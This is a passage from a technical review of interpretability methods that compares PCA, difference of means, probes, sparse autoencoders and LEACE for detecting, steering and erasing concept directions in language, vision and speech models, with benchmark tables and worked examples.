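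Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues used the same kind of name task with Pythia language models and a non-linear map built from an eight-layer invertible network. In the 410-million-parameter model, interchange intervention accuracy was nearly perfect throughout the model's training, even at the start, when its weights were random. The model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

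One reply is to allow only rotations, which are linear. With linear maps, accuracy roughly followed the model's progress in training and was close to perfect only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but can't justify the restriction formally. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps if there is already reason to believe that the concept is linear. DAS is therefore a poor test of linearity, and Lee and colleagues list many studies that also assume linearity to justify their methods. The restriction also doesn't prevent the illusion described by Makelov and colleagues, which needs only one direction.

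Testing on held-out data reveals memorisation. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear map failed on test sentences with names absent from training. But the effect of Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction persisted on new names, objects and sentence templates. The direction generalises because the disconnected neurons do vary with name order.

Untrained networks are a better check against both problems. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on random networks that performed at chance on the equality task. DAS couldn't raise the accuracy in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They concluded that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviour from random structure, which seems too strong given the result for large hidden layers. A safer practice is to fit the same map to an untrained copy of the network and count only the difference in accuracy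 between the trained and untrained networks. For Sutter and colleagues' non-linear map, that difference is close to zero. To check a single layer, one can randomise only that layer's weights. Makelov and colleagues did this with their MLP layer and found a direction with an even stronger effect than the original.

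## Do learned directions beat principal components?

Learned directions beat principal components by a wide margin in some comparisons and hardly at all in others. On matched pairs of sentences, Henry found that the difference of means beat PCA by only about 0.007 AUROC. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues' benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, the gap between the same two methods is 0.29. But in a newer benchmark for concepts with many values, such as animals, PCA does about as well as the best supervised methods. Differences in the data and tasks explain most of this disagreement.

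### AxBench

Wu and colleagues tested the language models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B at two layers each. For each layer, they drew 500 concepts from published descriptions of sparse autoencoder latents. Each concept had 144 training examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote the 72 that contained the concept. The other 72 were the Gemma model's own replies to unrelated instructions and were the same for every concept.

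The detection test used about 72 new passages per concept. Some of the negatives were deliberately hard because they used a related word in a different sense. For the concept of cranes as birds, a hard negative might mention a crane on a building site. Each method scored every token, and Wu and colleagues combined the token scores into one score per passage.

In the steering test, they added each direction to the activations while the model answered ten everyday instructions. A language model then gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The reply's score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, but a single rating of 0 makes the score 0. For each concept, they tried 14 steering strengths, chose the one that scored best on half the instructions and reported its score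 on the other half.

The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Role of the concept labels | Detection AUROC | Steering score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Fit the direction | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Fit the direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Rank-1 finetuning (ReFT-r1) | Fit the direction | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Autoencoder latent, chosen with labels | Choose the latent | 0.917 | 0.157 |
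| Word counts | Fit the classifier | 0.914 | – |
| Linear artificial tomography | None | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Autoencoder latent, chosen by description | None | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | Choose the examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Prompting | None | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The top three methods did not differ significantly at detection, and all three did far better than PCA. PCA seems to have been at a disadvantage, because Wu and colleagues fitted it only to the positive examples, after subtracting their mean. Subtracting the mean removes whatever a concept adds equally to all of them (see the section on PCA). However, they found no significant difference when they fitted PCA to all the examples instead.

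A likely reason is that the labels apply to whole passages, while the activations belong to single tokens. Most tokens in a passage about the Golden Gate Bridge are words like "the" and "was". Suppose a tenth of the tokens in positive passages express the concept, and expressing it shifts the activation by a vector s. Across all tokens in positive passages, the concept contributes a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 × ‖s‖² = 0.09‖s‖² along s, so centring doesn't remove it. If we add an equal number of tokens from negative passages, only a twentieth of all tokens express the concept, and the variance falls to 0.05 × 0.95 × ‖s‖², or about 0.05‖s‖². Adding negative passages can therefore make the concept harder to find with PCA. The difference of means is 0.1s, which has the same direction as s.

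Linear artificial tomography scored 0.06 higher than PCA, perhaps because Wu and colleagues scaled the difference between each random pair of activations to length 1. Without this scaling, the method would be nearly the same as PCA on all the activations.

AxBench also kept only the first principal component. For sparse autoencoders, it tested a second version that used the training labels to pick the latent with the highest AUROC, which raised detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. Using labels to pick the principal component might help PCA too. In the worked example with sentence length, the first component had an AUROC of 0.54 and the second 0.95, so using labels only to choose between them would have been enough to find a good detector. AxBench therefore shows only that the first principal component is a poor detector.

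### What the detection scores measure

Logistic regression on word counts, which uses no activations, had an AUROC of 0.914, so it ranked 8.6% of positive–negative pairs in the wrong order, compared with 5.8% for the difference of means. Wu and colleagues attribute its success to statistical regularities in text written by language models. The choice of concepts probably contributed too, since many published latent descriptions are about particular words and few are about abstract ideas. An AUROC of 0.94 on this test is therefore weak evidence that a direction captures anything beyond vocabulary.

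The training data may also favour methods that use negative examples, because the positives and negatives have different authors. A direction that tracked only the author would score every positive above every ordinary negative, but would be at chance on the hard negatives, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both those and the positives. If half of the test negatives were hard, its AUROC would be (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, which is higher than PCA's even though the direction carries no information about the concept.

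AUROC also doesn't show how often a detector is wrong when it flags a rare concept, and most concepts are rare in ordinary text. Suppose a detector flags 90% of positive passages and 10% of negative ones. If half the passages are positive, 90% of its flags are correct, but that share falls to 8% if only 1% are positive, because there are many more negatives to flag. Wu and colleagues tested this by adding 3,600 negatives per concept, so that about 1% of the passages were positive. The ranking of the methods by F1 hardly changed, but PCA and linear artificial tomography got substantially worse.

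### Good detectors can steer badly

Linear probes were nearly the best detectors in AxBench, but they steered slightly worse than PCA, with mean steering scores of 0.098 and 0.105. The difference is too small to matter. PCA was ahead at three of the four layers, but in head-to-head comparisons with sparse autoencoders, PCA won 43.1% of the time and the probe 43.0%. Both methods nearly failed at steering, since a method would average 0.1 if one reply in 15 scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0.

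Comparing the probe with the difference of means is more informative. They tied at detection, but at steering the probe scored 0.098 and the difference of means scored 0.239. This fits the distinction between filters and patterns, because the weights a filter uses to cancel noise from other properties also shift the activation along those properties during steering. In the rescaled version of the sentence-length example, adding the filter (0.6, −1) to an activation changes length by 1.67 units for every unit it changes the concept.

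The choice of steering strengths may have widened the gap. For each direction, Wu and colleagues took the highest score of any activation in the detection data and multiplied it by 14 different factors to get the strengths. A filter such as a probe often relies on coordinates that vary little, so its scores tend to be small. Wu and colleagues would then have tested smaller pushes for a probe than for the difference of means. However, increasing the factor made the replies follow the instruction less well for every method.

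ReFT-r1 steered more than twice as well as the difference of means. Its training rewards directions that produce text containing the concept, which probably explains part of the advantage. The training can't be the whole explanation, because the supervised steering vector trains on the same kind of text and had the lowest steering score, 0.026. All three methods scored well below prompting, which needs no access to the activations, although ReFT-r1 came close at layer 10 of the smaller model, with 0.633 against 0.698. In the larger model, prompting scored about 1.07 and ReFT-r1 at most 0.63.

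Using labels to choose the autoencoder latent had a similarly uneven effect, raising detection by 0.22 but lowering steering slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. Even if a latent responds best to a concept, its decoder vector evidently won't necessarily produce that concept.

### A reply on behalf of sparse autoencoders

Jørgensen and Hansen argued in May 2026 that AxBench had underrated sparse autoencoders. They name latents by matching them to tags on Stack Exchange posts, as the section on unsupervised methods described. They did this for 11 forums, on subjects from cooking to law, and for two layers of Gemma-2-9B. For each forum, they discarded rare tags and latents that seemed unlikely to affect the output, then kept at most the 50 best latent-tag pairs.

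On several forums, these latents steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, a finetuning method that trains small additions to a model's weights. In AxBench's tests of the same model, LoRA had scored about 0.6 and sparse autoencoders between 0.14 and 0.19. Prompting still worked better than the latents.

A more lenient test doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 randomly chosen latents, using the latents' published descriptions, and the results were largely consistent with AxBench's low scores. The latents their method selected steered better than random ones when both kept their published descriptions, so the gain comes partly from picking better latents and not only from describing them better.

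This selection makes the result less applicable to someone who already has a concept in mind. AxBench requires each method to steer toward a given concept, even if the method represents it poorly. Jørgensen and Hansen instead kept the concepts for which the dictionary had a good latent. The comparison with LoRA is also uneven because LoRA was scored on AxBench's concepts, and Stack Exchange tags such as "baseball" are simpler. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on AxBench's concepts, which suggests that the tags are easier.

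The ratings may also be unreliable. Jørgensen and Hansen found replies on the requested topic that the language model judge had rated 0 for containing it. In a small trial, Danish students generally gave somewhat higher ratings than the judge, though there was no clear evidence that the judge favoured one steering method over another. The study did not test PCA, so it strengthens the case for sparse autoencoders but does not change the comparison between PCA and the difference of means.

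### Concepts with many values

AxBench's concepts are either present or absent, but in *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) studied six concepts that can take many values: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days of the week and years. For each value, they had GPT-5 write 100 sentences ending in the word for it, such as "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is Egypt." They removed the last word and recorded the activation just before it, where the model being studied is about to name the value.

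Most of the methods return a centre b and a matrix L whose columns are k perpendicular directions. To test them, Appapogu and colleagues drew random points

p = b + Lz,

where the k entries of z are independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation σ. While the model answered an unrelated prompt, they replaced its activation a with (1 − α)a + αp. A good subspace for animals should make the model mention animals, and different points should produce different animals. The score is again a harmonic mean from 0 to 2, with diversity as a fourth component. The four models were two sizes of Gemma 3, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-4B.

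| Method | Gemma (1B) | Gemma (27B) | Llama (8B) | Qwen (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise difference of means | 1.59 | 1.45 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| Factor analysis | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
| PCA | 1.58 | 1.44 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| Linear probe | 1.54 | 1.35 | 1.17 | 1.24 |
| Mixture of factor analysers | 1.40 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| Autoencoder latents | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Single difference of means | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
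| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 1.02 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Random points around the centre | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.61 |

PCA is within 0.06 of the best of these subspace methods in every model, which is less than the variation between concepts and data splits. It also ties or slightly beats the linear probe everywhere. Yet Appapogu and colleagues used PCA much as Wu and colleagues had, on centred positive examples. That is the right choice here because the goal is to find how animals differ from one another. Subtracting the mean removes what all animals have in common, and the centre b then restores it.

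The near-tie with the difference of means has a simple mathematical explanation. The pairwise version takes the difference between the mean activations of every two values, such as lion and eagle, and finds the main directions among these differences. If there are K values with means μ₁, …, μ_K, and μ̄ is the average of those means, then

the sum over all pairs of (μᵢ − μⱼ)(μᵢ − μⱼ)ᵀ = K × the sum over i of (μᵢ − μ̄)(μᵢ − μ̄)ᵀ.

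The right side is proportional to the covariance of the K means, so the pairwise difference of means is equivalent to running PCA on one average per animal instead of on every sentence. Ordinary PCA also includes the variation among sentences about the same animal, such as the 100 about lions. If this variation is small compared with the differences between animals, the two methods return nearly the same subspace.

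PCA did somewhat worse at one test of generalisation. Appapogu and colleagues withheld some values from the training data and counted how many items the steered model mentioned that were not in that data. For vehicles in Gemma-3-1B, the average was 37 with PCA, 73 with the pairwise difference of means and 76 with factor analysis. But the gap was much smaller for animals, and for vehicles in Gemma-3-27B all three methods averaged between 20 and 22.

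### The centre and the directions

The large gap between subspaces and single directions is harder to interpret because they differ in more than number of dimensions. The subspaces for PCA, factor analysis, the probe and the pairwise difference of means pass through the mean activation of the concept's examples, while the single directions pass through the origin.

The centre, b, matters a great deal. When Appapogu and colleagues set it to zero for the subspace methods, the scores fell in all four models. In Gemma-3-1B, a single direction through the right centre did nearly as well as 16 directions, though the extra directions helped slightly for some concepts.

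The sampling procedure also puts single directions at a disadvantage. If z comes from a Gaussian with mean zero and the line passes through the origin, as Appapogu and colleagues describe, half the points lie on the side away from the concept. Most steering methods instead add a positive multiple of the direction. Appapogu and colleagues tried this and found that the model often kept mentioning the same few animals, which lowers their diversity score. Their result is good evidence that one direction through the origin doesn't cover a whole category, but it is a poor test of whether the direction can make the model mention the category at all.

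Appapogu and colleagues tested how much the directions contribute beyond the centre by drawing points around b in all d dimensions. In Gemma-3-1B, this scored 1.39, not far below PCA's 1.58, so the centre accounts for most of the score in that model. In the other three models, it scored between 0.31 and 0.63, and the researchers conclude that the directions matter there.

However, noise in all directions can also fail because its points lie much farther from the centre. The typical distance is about σ√k in a k-dimensional subspace and σ√d in the full space, so with the same σ, k = 4 and d = 4,096, the points in the full space are 32 times as far away. The noise seems to have disrupted Llama and Qwen, whose replies averaged 0.64 and 0.27 for fluency, compared with 1.83 and 1.75 for PCA. In Gemma-3-27B, the text stayed fairly fluent but seldom mentioned the concept. Drawing points from a random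 subspace with the same centre, dimension and spread would be a better control, since it would change only the directions.

### Six axes for skin images

In *DDxBasis*, Huang, McKay and Durr (November 2026) compare PCA with learned bases for a different purpose, summarising a medical image classifier in a few axes. Their classifier for skin lesions computes 144 unnamed features from a frozen vision model. Each has a strength between 0 and 1 and adds evidence for one or more diagnoses. They learned a basis that groups the features into six axes with opposite poles, and compared it with 19 other ways of extracting six axes from the same features.

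They graded each basis on six properties, from 0 to 1. The table shows five. Exactness is the share of the difference between two diagnoses' scores that the axes explain. Balance is higher when the axes contribute more equally to decisions. Distinctness is higher when the axes are less correlated among images with the same diagnosis. Coherence is high when features on the same pole increase together and features on opposite poles change in opposite directions. Reproducibility is the correlation between corresponding axes from different training runs, taken for the axis that matches worst.

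| Method | Exactness | Balance | Distinctness | Coherence | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| PCA with varimax rotation | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| PCA with promax rotation | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| Sparse PCA | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| Whitened PCA | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| TopK sparse autoencoder | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
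| Learned basis | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Varimax and promax rotate the principal components so that each feature loads mainly on one, and promax lets the resulting axes correlate. In the first four rows, Huang and colleagues used the components to divide the 144 features among the axes. This makes the explanation exact, but the axes are correlated, unlike ordinary principal components. Whitened PCA doesn't divide up the features, so its axes are more distinct but leave 43% of the difference between diagnoses unexplained.

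The learned basis scores best overall, although the PCA variants that divide up the features are more coherent. But Huang and colleagues trained it for balance, distinctness, coherence and reproducibility, so it would be expected to do well on them. Removing the relevant part of the training objective reduced distinctness from 0.91 to 0.39 and reproducibility from 0.83 to 0.19, both well below PCA. The advantage therefore comes from particular terms in the objective. On the sixth property, how well the axes predict the original 144 strengths, PCA and the learned basis both scored 0.98.

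None of these properties measures whether an axis isolates a named concept, but an experiment in which Huang and colleagues planted a known feature comes closer. They drew a green dot on 90% of the melanomas in the training images and on 5% of the other lesions, so the classifier learned to associate the dot with melanoma. One pole of one axis carried 83% of the dot's effect on the evidence for melanoma, although the training labels did not mark the dot. When they moved the dots to other diagnoses, accuracy was 58%, and removing that axis raised it to 78%. This is good evidence that the learned basis can gather a scattered feature into one axis. They report the test only for their own basis, so PCA might have done the same.

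### What decides the outcome

The choice of data can matter more than the choice between PCA and a supervised method. The gap between PCA and the difference of means is about 40 times as large in AxBench as in Henry's experiment. Henry applied uncentred PCA to matched pairs, where the concept is often the largest consistent difference. AxBench applied centred PCA to the tokens of varied passages, where other differences are usually larger.

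Labels matter because variance alone doesn't identify a concept, but they don't have to be used to fit the direction. In MAxBench, PCA is fitted without labels showing which sentences are about a lion, but it is fitted only on sentences that end in an animal, and selecting those sentences is a form of supervision. For a yes-or-no concept in mixed text, labels must be used more directly, either to fit the direction or to choose a component afterwards.

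Using more principal components helps PCA capture a concept that doesn't lie along the first one. For example, the subspace spanned by the first eight components fully contains a concept that lies along the fifth. But it also contains whatever lies along the other seven components, so a subspace that works well for detecting or steering a concept may still be far from isolating it.

For a yes-or-no concept with labelled examples, the difference of means is the better default. It takes as little compute as PCA, doesn't require the concept to be the largest source of variance, and steered better than both PCA and the probe in AxBench. PCA is a reasonable choice for mapping variation *within* a concept, as long as the data are centred on the concept's mean. If the aim is only to produce text about the concept, not to learn how the model represents it, prompting is usually better than either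 method.

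## How is it shown that the concept is in the direction and nowhere else?

The benchmarks in the last section measured how well directions detect or produce a concept. A direction can do both without isolating the concept, because other parts of the activation may also encode it. Researchers therefore measure how well the direction separates examples with the concept from examples without it, then remove the direction from the activation and test how well they can still predict the concept from what remains.

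### Scores along one direction

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of examples that fall on the correct side of a threshold. The standardised distance d′ and AUROC need no threshold. If both classes have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, each of the three measures determines the other two. For example, d′ = 3 corresponds to an AUROC of Φ(3/√2) = 0.98 and, for equally common classes and a threshold halfway between the means, to an accuracy of Φ(3/2) = 93%. Near the top of the scale, d′ is easier to compare, because AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.999 look alike but correspond to d′ values of 2.9 and 4.4.

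As the last section noted, AUROC doesn't show how many of a detector's flags are wrong when the concept is rare, and neither does d′. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, does:

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

Here p is the share of positives, TPR (recall) is the share of positives that the detector flags, and FPR is the share of negatives that it flags. The table shows results for the detector with d′ = 3 on 10,000 texts, 100 of which contain the concept. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Thresholds are in standard deviations above the mean score of the negatives.

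| Threshold | Positives found | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 93 | 661 | 12% | 0.22 |
| 2.33 | 75 | 99 | 43% | 0.55 |
| 2.8 | 58 | 25 | 70% | 0.63 |

The AUROC is 0.98 in every row. The first threshold is the halfway point. If half the texts were positive, its precision and F1 would both be 0.93. When only 1% are positive, it produces seven false alarms for every correct detection. Its accuracy is still 93%, but a detector that never flags anything would reach 99%.

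*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) points out that recall at an FPR of 1% can matter more than AUROC when false alarms are costly. In the second row, this recall is 75%. Even at this FPR, more than half the alarms are false, so the permitted FPR should depend on how rare the concept is.

The third threshold gives the highest F1. Wu and colleagues also chose the threshold that maximised F1 for each method in AxBench. If the same passages are used to choose the threshold and to compute F1, the result is the highest F1 the method could have reached on those passages, and a threshold fixed beforehand would do somewhat worse.

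### What a score has to beat

A perfect score on the training examples is little evidence that a direction tracks the concept. *Probing the Probes* (2025) trained logistic regressions for 148 concepts, and each classified all its training examples correctly. This is common when activations have many more dimensions than there are examples, and it happens even with random labels. The direction therefore has to be tested on examples that weren't used to fit it.

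A second comparison uses random directions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studies a direction that separates honesty-test prompts from ordinary user conversations. The researchers also drew random unit vectors at every layer of six models and scored the same prompts with them. The random vectors stayed near an AUROC of 0.5, while the trained directions reached at least 0.7.

The informative result of this control is the spread of the AUROCs, which was narrow in this case. Their average would be about 0.5 for any data, because a vector v and its opposite −v are equally likely to be drawn, and if v has an AUROC of 0.8, −v has one of 0.2. The spread can be wide in other data. For example, if the distance between the class means is as large as the typical distance of an example from its own class mean, a random direction has a d′ of about 1 or −1, which gives an AUROC of 0.76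 or 0.24.

Comparison with random directions also can't rule out that the trained direction tracks something that merely accompanies the concept. For instance, test prompts and user conversations differ in format and topic, so a direction for format would easily beat a random one at telling them apart. Hard negatives, like those in AxBench, address this problem. Wu and colleagues had a language model list phrases related to a concept and keep those with several meanings. A direction that only detects the word fails on passages that use it in an unrelated sense. But each set of hard negatives tests only for the confusion it was designed for. A passage about a crane on a building site doesn't test whether the direction for the bird also responds to passage length.

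### Copies outside the direction

In a post for SaferAI, an organisation that aims to audit advanced AI models, Fabien writes the full claim about a concept direction as a sum:

activation = c(x) + rest(x).

The claim is that an activation splits into a part along the direction, which depends only on the concept, and a part perpendicular to it, which depends only on the input's other properties. A high AUROC supports a small part of this claim, that c(x) varies with the concept. Fabien tested directions by swapping c(x) between sentences that differed in gender, but acknowledged that a direction carrying all the information in the activation would also pass this test perfectly. Fabien therefore added tests on unrelated concepts.

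The four measures of Naowarat and colleagues cover both parts of the sum. The best and worst cases for each measure come from two reference points, a probe on the full activation and a baseline that always predicts the most common class.

| Measure | What the probe predicts, and from where | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | The concept, from the subspace (accuracy) | Full activation | Guessing |
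| Leakage | The concept, from the rest (accuracy) | Guessing | Full activation |
| Purity | Another concept, from the subspace (error) | Guessing | Full activation |
| Interference | Another concept, from the rest (error) | Full activation | Guessing |

The reference points matter because a leakage of 54% is close to chance for two balanced classes but far above it for 40. They also show when the test is uninformative, since leakage will be low for any subspace if a probe can hardly read the concept from the full activation.

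A small example shows how a redundant copy affects these measures. Let c be +1 if a text has the concept and −1 if not, and let t be +1 if the text is about sport and −1 if it is about politics. All four combinations are equally common. The activation has three coordinates:

a = (c + noise, c + more noise, t),

where the first noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the second has one of 1. The second coordinate is therefore a poorer copy of the first. The table gives the results of logistic probes when one removes each direction by an ordinary perpendicular projection.

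| Direction | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 99% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| First coordinate, (1, 0, 0) | 98% | 84% | 50% | 0% |
| Filter, (4, 1, 0) | 99% | 77% | 50% | 0% |
| Difference of means, (1, 1, 0) | 96% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Difference of means, biased data, (1, 1, 1) | 91% | 75% | 41% | 25% |

The first coordinate predicts the concept with 98% accuracy, but a probe on what remains after removing it still reaches 84% because the second copy is untouched. The filter direction, which discriminant analysis and logistic regression find, is the best predictor, but removing it leaves most of the second copy in place because the filter gives that noisy copy little weight. The difference of means predicts slightly worse, but it points in the direction the activation moves when the concept c changes, so removing it eliminates both copies.

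The last row is for the case where every positive training example was about sport and every negative one about politics. The direction then includes the topic and does worse on all four measures, although its 91% retention would look respectable on its own.

### From nullspace projection to LEACE

To show that a concept is nowhere else, researchers must remove the direction and find that no probe of the chosen kind can do better than guessing. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) did this in *Null It Out* with a method called iterative nullspace projection. They trained a linear classifier, projected the data so that all of the classifier's scores became zero, trained a new classifier on the result, and repeated the process until new classifiers could no longer predict the concept.

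They applied it to the GloVe embeddings of 7,500 words at the "he" end of the he–she direction, 7,500 at the "she" end and 7,500 neutral ones. Before the projections, a linear classifier distinguished the two gendered groups with 100% accuracy, as expected for groups defined by a direction. After 35 rounds of projection, its accuracy was 49.3%.

In the worked example, the method needs two rounds. The first removes (4, 1, 0) and reduces accuracy from 99% to 77%. The second removes (1, −4, 0) and reduces it to 50%, but together the two rounds erase the first two coordinates entirely. The difference between those coordinates never carried the concept and could have carried something else. A single projection along the difference of means would have been enough. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found the same for gender in word embeddings in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat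 around the Bush*. One such projection prevented linear classifiers from detecting gender about as well as 35 rounds did, and changed the words' nearest neighbours less.

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves why this works. If the classes have the same mean activation, no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, such as logistic loss. This is because, for a convex loss, the average loss within a class is at least the loss at the class's average score. When the means are equal, all classes have the same average score, so replacing every score with that number never increases the expected loss. The converse of the result also holds.

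Many projections make the means equal. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance. With W as the whitening matrix from the section on concept whitening (WᵀW = T⁻¹) and μ as the mean activation, it is

r(a) = a − W⁻¹PW(a − μ),

where P is the perpendicular projection onto the whitened differences between class means. LEACE thus whitens the activation, finds the part that lies along those differences, converts that part back to the original coordinates and subtracts it. For a yes-or-no concept with a difference of means Δ, the formula simplifies to

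r(a) = a − [ΔᵀT⁻¹(a − μ) / ΔᵀT⁻¹Δ] Δ.

The number in brackets is a score on the filter T⁻¹Δ. LEACE multiplies the pattern Δ by this score and subtracts the result. Adding Δ to a raises the score by 1, so LEACE subtracts one more Δ. The two class means differ by Δ, so they become equal after the subtraction.

In the worked example, the filter's estimate of c is (4a₁ + a₂)/5, and LEACE subtracts this estimate from each of the first two coordinates. For the activation (0.5, 2.5, 1), the estimate is 0.9, so LEACE returns (−0.4, 1.6, 1). The perpendicular projection instead subtracts the plain average of the two coordinates, 1.5, and returns (−1, 1, 1). Over all activations, the average squared change is 2.40 for LEACE and 2.63 for the perpendicular projection.

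The difference is much larger for concepts with many classes. Belrose and colleagues erased 18 parts of speech from BERT's activations. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, one fewer than the number of classes because the deviations of the class means from the overall mean cancel out. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than chance.

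The guarantee concerns expected loss, not accuracy. Suppose every negative example scores 0, while 90% of positives score 1 and the other 10% score −9. Both classes have a mean of 0, so logistic regression gives the score zero weight, but a threshold of 0.5 classifies 95% of a balanced set correctly. The guarantee also covers only linear classifiers, and non-linear ones often recover much of the erased concept (see the next section).

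### Separate data for the eraser and the probe

LEACE makes the means equal on the data used to fit it, but only approximately equal on other data, so test examples may well contain a readable remnant of the concept. A common experimental design misses such a remnant because it uses the same training set to fit LEACE and to train the probe. The means are identical on that set, so the probe learns nothing and does no better than guessing on the test set.

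Naowarat and colleagues therefore divide the data into three parts. They estimate the subspace on the first, train the probes on the second and report scores on the third.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a strong concept, the squared distance left between the class means after erasure grows with d/n, the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples used for fitting. This distance doesn't depend on how strong the concept was. With two equally common classes and whitened activations, each coordinate of the estimated difference between the means has an error variance of 4/n. LEACE removes the estimated direction and leaves roughly the error, so d′ is about 2√(d/n).

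He and colleagues tested LEACE on four image models with 768-dimensional activations, using 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces. They fitted each eraser on about 93,000 photographs and trained the probes on photographs of other people. On the data used for fitting, the AUROC of a linear probe was exactly 0.5 in every case. On new photographs it averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the model. For this number of photographs and dimensions, the formula gives a d′ of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.55, so estimation error is enough to explain the leakage. With only 1,000 examples, the formula gives a d′ of 1.75 and an AUROC of 0.89, so an eraser fitted to a small dataset may hardly protect new examples.

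### Gender and profession in BERT

The gender subspaces in BERT from the first section come from this three-way split. Naowarat and colleagues compared five ways of estimating them. Logistic regression and discriminant analysis are classifiers. Centroid PCA, which applies PCA to the class means, and the covariance between activations and labels both use differences between class means without whitening. The fifth method is LEACE. In the table, purity and interference refer to profession, and all figures are percentages.

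| Estimator | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| Discriminant analysis | 99.3 | 99.0 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Centroid PCA | 99.2 | 58.2 | 68.3 | 30.5 |
| Covariance | 99.1 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Random subspace | 60.3 | 99.1 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Best case | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |

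The table quantifies the difference reported in the first section. A new probe still predicts gender with 98.7% accuracy after logistic regression's direction is removed, but with only 58.6% accuracy after LEACE, which is five points above guessing.

The covariance method leaks exactly as much as LEACE. When two projections set the same directions to zero, as He and colleagues note, retrained linear models make the same predictions from what remains. Both methods remove the differences between class means, so their leakage has to be nearly equal. LEACE makes a smaller edit, and its filter gives a better reading of the concept inside the subspace. Gender can be read almost perfectly there with any method, but for the 28 professions, retention is 76.0% with LEACE and 72.0% with the covariance method.

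The low leakage also depends on the version of the network. Naowarat and colleagues repeated the test on five copies of BERT that had been trained further to predict professions. LEACE's leakage for gender rose to 68.5%, although gender had become slightly harder to read from the full vector.

### Phones and speakers in HuBERT

HuBERT, a speech model that turns a recording into a sequence of vectors, was a harder test. Naowarat and colleagues looked for two concepts in its eleventh layer: which of 39 phones (speech sounds) is being spoken, and who is speaking. They estimated the subspaces on five hours of speech from 40 speakers. They then trained the probes on 240 minutes of speech from 40 other speakers and tested them on another 100 minutes from those same speakers. The speaker subspace therefore had to work for voices that were not used to estimate it.

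| Estimator | Phone retention | Phone leakage | Speaker retention | Speaker leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 87.0 | 85.6 | 47.3 | 63.0 |
| Discriminant analysis | 82.5 | 86.0 | 48.8 | 63.6 |
| Centroid PCA | 76.6 | 29.6 | 18.1 | 54.3 |
| Covariance | 76.6 | 29.6 | 18.0 | 54.4 |
| LEACE | 82.6 | 29.6 | 48.9 | 54.4 |
| Random subspace | 57.9 | 87.6 | 7.5 | 77.4 |
| Best case | 87.8 | 7.8 | 79.9 | 2.7 |

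LEACE again has about the same retention as discriminant analysis and the same leakage as the covariance method, as the algebra predicts. It is the best of the five overall, but its subspaces don't fully contain either concept. A probe outside its phone subspace identifies 30% of phones, compared with 8% for guessing. For speakers, the probe does better outside the subspace than inside it.

When Naowarat and colleagues estimated the speaker subspace on the same recordings that trained the probes, leakage fell from 54% to the guessing level of 2.7%. A study with the usual two-way split would therefore have reported perfect erasure. That split reuses both the recordings and the speakers, so this comparison can't separate their effects. New speakers are probably the main cause of the leakage, and including more speakers and more dimensions reduced it, as a later section describes.

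The random subspace is a useful check on claims of separation. All five phone subspaces carry little information about the speaker, with error rates of 93% to 95% where guessing gives 97%. But the random subspace has an error rate of 92.5%, so these rates are weak evidence of separation. The speaker subspaces differ more. A probe for phones has an error rate of 88% in LEACE's speaker subspace, 42% in a random one and 39% in the one from centroid PCA. Earlier studies had used centroid PCA to argue that HuBERT-like models represent phones and speakers separately. Removing its speaker subspace does leave phones intact, as those studies found, but the subspace itself carries as much information about phones as a random one.

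### Erased overall, readable within a group

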